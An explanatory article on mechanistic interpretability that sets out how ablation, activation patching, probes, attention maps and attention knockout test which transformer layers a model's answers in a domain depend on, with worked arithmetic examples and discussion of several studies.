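# Causal intervention on the layers of language models: testing and changing how they reason in particular domains

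## Layers, activations and what a causal test is

In a causal intervention on a language model, a researcher changes something partway through a single run of the model, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the answer with the one the unchanged model gives. Changing the output of one or more layers tests whether the answer depends on them. Researchers use these tests to find out which layers matter in a particular domain, meaning a family of tasks that share subject matter or require similar reasoning, such as arithmetic, code, medicine or finance. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does through the parts and steps of its computation.

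### From a prompt to an answer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Given some text, such a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which might be split into "cam", "emb" and "ert". Suppose the prompt "3 + 4 =" is split into four tokens.

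The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. Four tokens give four vectors, one at each position in the text. A vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At this point the vector at "=" contains no information about the 3 or the 4.

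Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". After "=", it would give the same prediction whatever sum came before it.

A layer is one block of the transformer and consists of an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues instead call each of the two parts a layer and the pair a residual block.

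The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. At the position "=", a head computes a vector called the query and compares it with a vector called the key at "=" and at each earlier position. It turns the results into attention weights, which are shares that add up to one. The head's output at "=" mixes information from these positions in proportion to the weights. If a head puts most of its weight on the "4", information about the 4 arrives at "=". The MLP part handles each position separately. It expands the vector there, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original width.

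After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. It multiplies that vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*, course notes). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If "7", "8" and "1" were the only candidates, with logits of 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a written-out solution of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through all the layers.

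Activations are the numbers and vectors that a model computes between its input and its output. They depend on the prompt, unlike the weights, which stay the same once training ends.

### Why layers come apart

From the embedding to the unembedding there runs, at each position, a single vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. Write $h_l$ for the stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ for the output of that layer's attention part and $m_l$ for the output of its MLP part. In a modern "pre-norm" transformer, each part works from a rescaled (normalised) copy of the stream:

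$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l))$$

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

The third line is the one that matters for interventions. Apply it over and over and the final vector turns out to be the embedding plus a long sum with two terms for each layer:

$$h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_L + m_L)$$

If a researcher sets $a_{20}$ and $m_{20}$ to zero, then $h_{20} = h_{19}$, and layer 21 receives a vector of the usual size that still contains everything the first 19 layers contributed. If layers replaced the vector instead of adding to it, zeroing one layer would also erase the contributions of all earlier layers. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can also multiply each term by the unembedding matrix to get that term's direct contribution to the logits. This is slightly idealised, because a final normalisation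 before the unembedding rescales each term by an amount that depends on all the others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the components behind a model's behaviour, leaves normalisation out of its equations for simplicity, as does much of the literature.

Although the outputs are summed, their effects are not additive. Layer 21 computes from a stream that includes layer 20's output, so deleting that output also changes $a_{21}$, $m_{21}$ and everything after them. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes features that one layer writes to a small subspace of the stream and later layers read from it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components remove an earlier layer's output from the stream by adding its negative.

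Many neurons also share the stream. If each MLP is four times as wide as the stream, the first 25 layers contain 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream. This makes it hard to tell from the stream's vector what layer 20 contributed, let alone what the contribution was for.

### Observing a layer and setting it

Suppose a researcher records layer 20's output on thousands of prompts and finds that it is large on sums and small on everything else. The layer's activity then correlates with arithmetic, but changing the layer might still not change the model's answers to sums.

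An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows how one event can predict another without causing it. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 10% to 90% and, separately, her chance of getting a migraine from 10% to 90%. The probability of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on days when she doesn't, even though eating bananas has no effect on her migraines. If she decided by a coin flip whether to eat one, the probability of a migraine would be 26% either way.

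The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ given that someone has *observed* $X$ to have the value $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ given that someone has *set* $X$ to $x$, overriding whatever normally determines it. For Cheryl, the first probability is 65% and the second is 26%.

A layer's output can correlate with a language model's answer without causing it, because the prompt may cause both. In an addition problem, for example, the digits may produce a large output at layer 20 and, by a route through other layers, the correct answer. The two will then occur together on every prompt in the dataset, even if the answer does not depend on layer 20. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a later layer can cancel a strong activation, so any effect of layer 20's output may not last. And even if that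 output carries information about the sum, the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond does anything with the word.

A causal test requires setting the activation. Formally, an intervention replaces one equation in a system and leaves the others unchanged. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If the gas is on high and an intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because changes travel only from causes to effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition to neural networks. It treats each activation as a variable computed from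 other variables by a function, and a "hard" intervention replaces that function with a constant.

In a transformer, then, setting layer 20's output leaves layers 1 to 19 as they were for the tokens already in the text, while layers 21 onwards recompute from the altered stream. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as a difference:

$$\Delta F = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

Here $o$ is the original activation, $\tilde{o}$ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and $F$ is a number that summarises the model's behaviour, such as the logit of "7". If setting layer 20's output to zero lowers the logit from 5 to 1, the effect is −4.

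Methods differ mainly in their choice of $\tilde{o}$. Ablation sets it to zero, an average or an unrelated value, which removes the layer's own contribution. Activation patching takes it from a run on a different prompt. In steering, $\tilde{o}$ is often the original activation plus a chosen vector. It then still depends on the prompt, so this kind of steering is not strictly a hard intervention, but Geiger and colleagues extend their definitions to cover it.

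### Necessary, sufficient and the exact rerun

Reports of these experiments often describe a layer as "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour, and both words refer to the result of an intervention. A layer is necessary for arithmetic if removing its contribution harms the model's arithmetic. Its activation is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying that activation produces the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it. For example, if a researcher copies layer 20's output from a run on "3 + 5 =" into a run on "3 + 4 =" and the answer changes from 7 to 8, the copied activation was sufficient for the change. It was sufficient only with all the other layers in place and working, because no layer adds numbers by itself.

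Neither property implies the other. In a standard puzzle about causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so neither throw was necessary. In a variant, Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Similarly, two layers of a network can do the same job, or a later layer can compensate when an earlier one fails. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers deactivated many attention heads with little observable effect on performance. So layer 20 may contribute to an answer in the normal run even if the model gives the same answer without it.

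Harm caused by removing a layer also needs careful interpretation. If arithmetic gets worse, the layer might be necessary for everything the model does, including grammar, and not just for arithmetic. Or the inserted value might be so unlike those the later layers received in training that they malfunction. Millière and Buckner therefore ask that a change in behaviour fit the hypothesis being tested and not be explained by such disturbance alone.

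Such claims are testable because researchers can run a network again exactly as before, with one thing changed. Outside computers, this is almost never possible. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of similar people who weren't exposed. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer, but we can't tell from these figures whether he would have developed it anyway. It may be that 6 of the 11 cases per hundred exposed people would have happened without asbestos, or that asbestos caused all 11 and prevented 6 others. Both possibilities fit the figures equally well. The probability that Ted's cancer depended on the asbestos could therefore be anywhere from about 45% to 100%, and nobody can rerun his life without the exposure to find out.

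A researcher can run the same prompt through a language model again. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but they cannot return a brain to the state it was in a moment before. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists several advantages of studying artificial networks: recordings contain no noise, neurons don't tire or change between experiments, researchers can inspect every connection and weight, and colleagues at different institutions can examine the same neuron. Tokens are usually chosen at random, so the main precaution is to turn the randomness off or compare the logits, which the model computes before a token is chosen.

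Exact measurement does not guarantee a correct interpretation. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and activations account for everything it does. People still lack a description they can follow, such as "these layers carry out the addition". An intervention measures the exact effect of one change on the prompts tested. A claim about arithmetic in general extends that result to untested prompts, where it can fail.

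### What "control" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the view, held by some philosophers, that a cause is something we could manipulate in the right way to change its effect. Talk of "controlling" a model's reasoning in a domain draws on this idea, but it can mean either finding the layers on which the domain's answers depend or acting on the layers to change those answers, preferably for the better. Zhang and colleagues observe that the operation may be identical in both cases and only the purpose differs, with the first meant to diagnose the model and the second to influence its behaviour.

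A test can show that a layer matters to a model's reasoning without showing how to improve that reasoning. If removing layer 20 ruins a model's arithmetic, the researcher has found a way to make the arithmetic worse. To improve it, the researcher would need to know what to put into layer 20 instead, and the removal experiment does not show that.

Both aims require access to the model's internals. A chat window or commercial programming interface typically returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, and does not let users set $h_{20}$. Outside researchers therefore work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company's own staff can also run these experiments on its unreleased or closed systems. Computing time also limits the experiments, because each intervention needs its own run. Testing each layer of a 96-layer model once takes 96 extra runs per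 prompt, and testing every pair of layers takes 4,560.

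## What attention maps and probes show about layers, and what they leave out

An ordinary run of a language model already computes every attention weight and activation, so researchers can record them without the extra runs that interventions need. Zhang and colleagues describe intervention-based methods as rigorous about causes but computationally intensive. Researchers therefore often start with recordings, and many claims about what a layer does are based on these alone.

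### What researchers record

An attention map shows the weights of one attention head as a grid. Each row stands for a position that gathers information, and each column for a position it can gather from. On the prompt "3 + 4 =", the row for "=" might contain the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, where 0.7 is the weight on "4". Colouring each cell by its weight turns the grid into a heatmap.

A large model can produce thousands of these grids per prompt, so researchers condense them. A common summary is attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its weights $\alpha_j$:

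$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

The entropy is 0 if all the weight is on one position and highest if the weights are equal, which for four positions gives $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The row above has an entropy of about 0.94. Averaging over the heads in a layer gives one number per layer. The maximum rises with the number of positions, so longer prompts tend to have higher entropy whatever the task.

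The norm of an activation is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If layer 20's output has a large norm on a prompt, the layer adds a lot to the residual stream for that prompt. The norm doesn't show what the layer adds or whether any later layer uses it.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a sum is greater than 9. She records the stream after layer 20 on many addition prompts, labels each prompt "yes" or "no", and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

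$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_{20} + b)}}$$

is high for the first group and low for the second. She then measures accuracy on prompts that she left out of the fitting, and repeats the procedure at every layer to get a curve of accuracy by depth. The held-out prompts are essential. The stream has thousands of entries, and with fewer prompts than entries a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy leaves open that the model encodes it in some more complicated way.

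All of these methods observe a run without setting anything in it, so on their own they can show only correlations.

### The 2019 dispute over attention

Attention weights seem more informative than other recordings because the model uses them to combine its inputs. By 2019, many papers presented heatmaps of these weights as explanations of why a model gave its answer. Three papers that year tested whether this was justified. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. In these models, an attention layer weights the resulting vectors, and a classifier uses the weighted sum.

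Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and with leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

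They also changed the attention weights directly, first by shuffling them at random and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts. An exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few telltale words identify the positive cases. Moving the weights away from those words changed the prediction.

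In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased items from a classifier's attention by setting their weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to one, and running the classifier again. In one kind of model, whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, they erased either the sentence with the highest weight or another chosen at random. On 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the classification. They then erased items one after another until the classification changed, in order of either attention weight or gradient. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

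Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their replacement attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any actual model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can offer an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

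Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a baseline that gives every word equal weight. On a news dataset, it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. They excluded the two news datasets as test cases, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Next they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On some data the weights varied a lot, even without adversarial training to make them differ. They also put the trained weights into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, that network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original recurrent model's weights.

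Finally, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, the second model's weights were far from the original's, but its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. However, the simpler network scored only 0.700 with these adversarial weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights.

Both sides found that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, but they disagreed about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached its output. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations and concede that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful one cautious. How easy it is to find alternative weights also depends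 on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to produce different weights through adversarial training for question answering and for inference between sentences.

A claim that certain layers carry out a model's arithmetic is about what the answer depends on, so it needs a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention is that a second network can make good use of the first network's attention weights. This shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but the first network's answer on a given text may still not depend on those weights.

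### What an attention weight leaves out

The formula for a head's output shows what is missing from a heatmap. In the form used by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the output at one position is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \, (h_j W_V W_O)$$

where $h_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads from it and writes to the current position. The heatmap shows only $\alpha_j$. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a position whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on one whose vector has length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 0.5, so the position that looks unimportant on the map contributes more than five times as much.

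The map's columns are also labeled with tokens, but the head reads vectors that earlier layers have changed. By layer 20, the vector at "4" may also contain information about the "3" and the "+". This probably explains why attention did better in the 2019 experiments when each vector represented only its own word.

An attention map also leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, and it doesn't show the MLPs at all. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 as it completed factual sentences, and measured what share of the words readable from the subject's vector were related to the subject. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

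### Weights and probes compared with interventions

Several papers from 2026 record a quantity and intervene on it in the same model.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, examines a design that uses attention weights to control how information flows between layers. An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to the residual stream at full strength. With "block attention residuals", the layers are grouped into blocks, and each attention or MLP sublayer receives a weighted mixture of the embedding, the outputs of the finished blocks and the current block's output so far. The weights add up to one and depend on the input. Because they apply across depth rather than across tokens, they seem to show directly which earlier layers matter.

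Javadov used a public model with 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters instead of training a new one. The model had to choose, from four options, the value paired with a given key in a short list. For each source, he recorded the average weight, then set the weight to zero, rescaled the others and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

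| Source | Weight in attention parts | Cost of removal | Weight in MLP parts | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP parts, the embedding has less than half the weight of the block in progress, but removing it harms performance five times as much. In the attention parts, the most recent finished block receives nearly a tenth of the weight, but removing it does almost no harm. Part of the mismatch may arise because the weights are averaged over all depths, whereas nearly all of the embedding's effect comes from the first third of the layers. Removing a source may also do no harm because other sources can replace the information it carries. These results come from one small model,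 which chose correctly only 54% of the time before any removal.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with activation patching in a two-layer transformer that works on number theory instead of language. The model receives 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) and predicts with about 99% accuracy whether the curve's rank, which describes its rational solutions, is 0 or 1. For the patching, Konda copied the activation at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, and measured what share of the difference between the two outputs this removed.

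Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, but its weight in the attention head that Konda lists was below 0.01. Position 11 had the highest weight in the comparison, 0.101, and an effect below 0.01. All the effects are small, so no single position determines the answer.

The attention maps did correctly pick out prime positions in general. The numbers at those positions determine all the others, and across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more weight to primes than to composites. A heatmap would therefore have led a researcher to look at primes, but at the wrong ones. It would also have missed the component with the largest direct effect on the output, the second layer's MLP. All the attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

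Probes can mislead in the same way. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise from how the partner wrote. They trained probes to predict that expertise from the stream at the position just before the model's next turn, at every fourth of its 80 layers. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 0.32 for a classifier based on surface features of the text. By layer 40, the probes' accuracy was close to chance.

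They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's level, and added the difference between their activations to one of the two runs. An effect of 1 means a probe at the last layer responds as it does to the other conversation, and 0 means no change. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where probing worked best, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. Random vectors of the same size produced no such rise.

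The result at layer 8 is strong evidence against choosing where to intervene by the peak of a probe's accuracy, but weaker evidence that the early signal has no use. The patch changes only the position before the next turn, so later layers can still gather the partner's expertise from the rest of the conversation. The success of the late patches also needs careful interpretation, because few layers remain to alter what a late patch at the final position carries. The effect is also measured with a probe at a depth where probes for this property barely beat chance. Checking the model's output avoids that problem. Late patches replaced about a third of its five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none.

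Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a simpler setting, in which they knew in advance what the model had to compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream. Yet removing the directions found by the depth probe did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few of the directions for distance barely reduced it.

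The attention map, by contrast, directly indicated the cause. At each closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. The random connections carried hardly any weight to begin with, so a separate patching test is useful confirmation. In runs on corrupted strings, restoring the correct activation just before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, while restoring it just after recovered everything.

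However, further interventions, on the queries and keys, indicated that the directions for depth and distance help to compute the attention weights, so calling them "decodable but unused" would be too strong.

### A mixed case: recall and reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model recalls facts with one set of components and reasons with another. They chose components using recordings, then tested them with an intervention. Their 60 prompts were 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning tasks. Some reasoning tasks chained facts together, and others were puzzles from linguistics competitions, where the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from examples.

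For each prompt, Fartale and colleagues recorded the norm of the residual stream, the attention entropy and the size of the MLP output at the final token. They counted a layer as specialised if these measures differed reliably between the reasoning and recall prompts. "Specialised for reasoning" therefore means only that a layer's activity differs on reasoning prompts. The two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. The researchers aimed for equal length, but in their example the reasoning question is more than twice as long as the matching recall question, and length alone can change attention entropy.

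The paper's description of its results doesn't match its list of layers. According to the text, layers 0 to 6 mainly support recall, and reasoning is concentrated in layers 17 to 27. But the table of consistently specialised layers lists only three for reasoning (1, 2 and 18) and fifteen for recall (3 to 6, 8 to 15, 17, 19 and 25). Two of the three reasoning layers are therefore near the bottom of the model, and layers 17 to 27 include three recall layers but only one reasoning layer. The abstract describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the setup names only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work.

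Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random components of equal size lowered both by 2%. If the tests used the same 30 questions per task, the 15% and 14% drops amount to four or five questions each.

This is causal evidence about the components as a set, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the layers. Fartale and colleagues disabled the chosen layers together with chosen attention heads and MLP neurons from all over the model. Their analysis had marked 219 heads as specialised for reasoning, and the loss could come entirely from those. The small side effects suggest that the intervention was narrower than the list of layers implies, because zeroing 15 of 28 layers would normally ruin every kind of answer.

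To test the claim about depth, a researcher would disable only layers 17 to 27, or only layers 1, 2 and 18, and compare the damage with that from matched controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) also requires that this comparison use data that was not used to choose the components.

### Blocking attention

Attention can provide causal evidence if the researcher changes it. Geva and colleagues introduced a method called attention knockout, which stops one position from gathering information from another in chosen layers. A head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function. For position $r$, with query $q_r$, keys $K$ and head width $d$,

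$$\alpha_r = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_r K^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M_r\right)$$

The mask $M_r$ normally hides only later tokens. To block position $c$, the researcher sets its entry in $M_r$ to $-\infty$ for every head in the layer. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, that weight becomes zero, and the softmax rescales the others to sum to one. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, blocking the "4" leaves the other three weights at one third each. Serrano and Smith used the same arithmetic to erase weights in a classifier's last attention layer.

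Geva and colleagues applied the method to about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). For each layer, they blocked the last position from gathering information from chosen words across a window of layers around it, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J. Then they measured the change in the probability of the original answer.

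Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later.

The result depends on the size of the window, meaning the number of layers blocked at once. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the probability hardly changed, possibly because several layers pass on the same information. A researcher who tested only single layers would have concluded that none mattered. Longer windows also do more general harm, since they remove more of the context the model needs.

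Knockout can also produce misleading effects. These models depend heavily on the first position of the text, whatever word is there. When Geva and colleagues left attention to that position unblocked, the largest drop in probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The order of events stayed the same, but much of the original effect did not come from the content of the words.

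If knocking out attention between two positions in certain layers changes the model's answer, the answer depends on the direct route between those positions in those layers. The knockout does not show where the model stores the fact or what the MLPs do with the information. If the answer stays the same, the information may still be relevant, because it may already have travelled through a third position in an earlier layer.

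The findings may not carry over to other models either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports experiments that blocked the outputs of whole attention and MLP modules. In Qwen-based models, early attention modules contributed more to recalling facts than the MLPs did at the subject's last token, whereas in GPT-2 the early MLPs had contributed most to building up information about the subject.

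### Choosing what to test

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the move from heatmaps to ablation and concludes that attention maps remain useful as a source of hypotheses. One ordinary run produces all the attention weights, and a researcher can start by blocking the pairs of positions with the largest weights. Testing every pair would take far more runs. GPT-2 has 48 layers, and a 20-token prompt has 190 pairs of different positions, so blocking each pair separately in each layer would take 9,120 runs.

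How well an attention map shows which components to test depends on the model. In the bracket transformers, the most obvious connection on the map was the one that mattered. In Konda's model, a researcher who patched only the positions with the highest weights in that head would have tested position 11 and skipped position 31. It therefore makes sense to also test some components with low weights. If they matter as much as those with high weights, the map was a poor guide to that model.

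## Replacing a layer's activations with those from another run

Removing a layer's contribution can show that an answer depends on the layer, but not which part of the contribution matters. For example, layer 20's output at "=" may reflect the numbers in a sum, that the text is arithmetic, and that it is in English. Zeroing the output deletes all of this information at once. Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher can choose two prompts that differ in only one respect.

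### One patch from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers carry the second number in "3 + 4 =". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the donor run, the model processes "3 + 5 =" and the software saves its activations.
2. In the base run, the model processes "3 + 4 =" and the software records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "3 + 4 =" again, but the software overwrites one activation, such as layer 20's output at "=", with the saved one. All later layers recompute.

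Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. A convenient readout is the logit of "8" minus the logit of "7", which is positive when the model prefers the donor's answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully reproduces the donor run's value:

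$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{base}}{\text{donor} - \text{base}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the donor run, −2 in the base run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, and the model now gives 8 a higher logit than 7. With a patched value of −0.5, the effect would be 0.3, but 7 would still have the higher logit, so a researcher who only counted changed answers would miss the effect. The effect is below 0 if the patch moves the logit difference away from the donor value, and above 1 if it moves the difference past that value.

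The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it represents the language. Patching between prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" shows where the model selects which fact to recall.

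Patching activations between two prompts doesn't reveal the processing they share. If some layers detect that the task is addition, they do so on both "3 + 4 =" and "3 + 5 =", so swapping their outputs changes little. Patching from "3 × 4 =" might reveal these layers. This seriously limits claims about a whole domain, because patching between two prompts from the domain can't reveal the processing that all its prompts have in common.

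### Restoring an answer and breaking one

Researchers often use one prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, called "clean", and one that doesn't, called "corrupted". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

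Suppose layer 25 can produce the correct sum only if layer 10 has copied the first number to the "=" position and layer 12 has copied the second, and the corrupted prompt changes both numbers. Restoring only layer 10's output in the corrupted run doesn't fix the answer, because the second number is still wrong, but corrupting either layer's output in the clean run makes the answer wrong. Now suppose layers 10 and 12 copy the same number and layer 25 needs only one copy. Restoring either output then fixes the answer, and corrupting just one of them leaves it correct.

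A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, infers from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference would be wrong in the case where layer 25 needs both numbers, since layer 10 carries half of what it needs. A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends putting corrupted activations into a clean run to find redundant components, but in the example with two copies, patching in this direction finds nothing.

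Redundancy in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect when one component failed. Breaking that component would then reveal only about 30% of its normal contribution.

### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in a prompt changes how biased the model's prediction is. The indirect effect through a component is the change in bias when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the component is given the value it would have with "man". The direct effect is the change when the prompt contains "man" but the component keeps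 its "nurse" value.

Measuring the indirect effect therefore means activation patching with the "man" prompt as the donor. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, if the output changes only when both the component and the rest of the model change, both effects are zero even though the total effect is not.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same operation, called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model solves "3 + 4 + 2 =" by first computing 3 + 4 and holding the result, 7, in a certain activation. The researcher replaces that activation with the one from "1 + 1 + 5 =", where the partial sum is 2. If the hypothesis is right, the patched run should output 2 + 2 = 4, whereas the base run outputs 9 and the donor run outputs 7. An arbitrary disturbance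 is unlikely to produce that answer. Geiger and colleagues later extended the definition to cases where the copied value comes from a run that itself had an interchange intervention.

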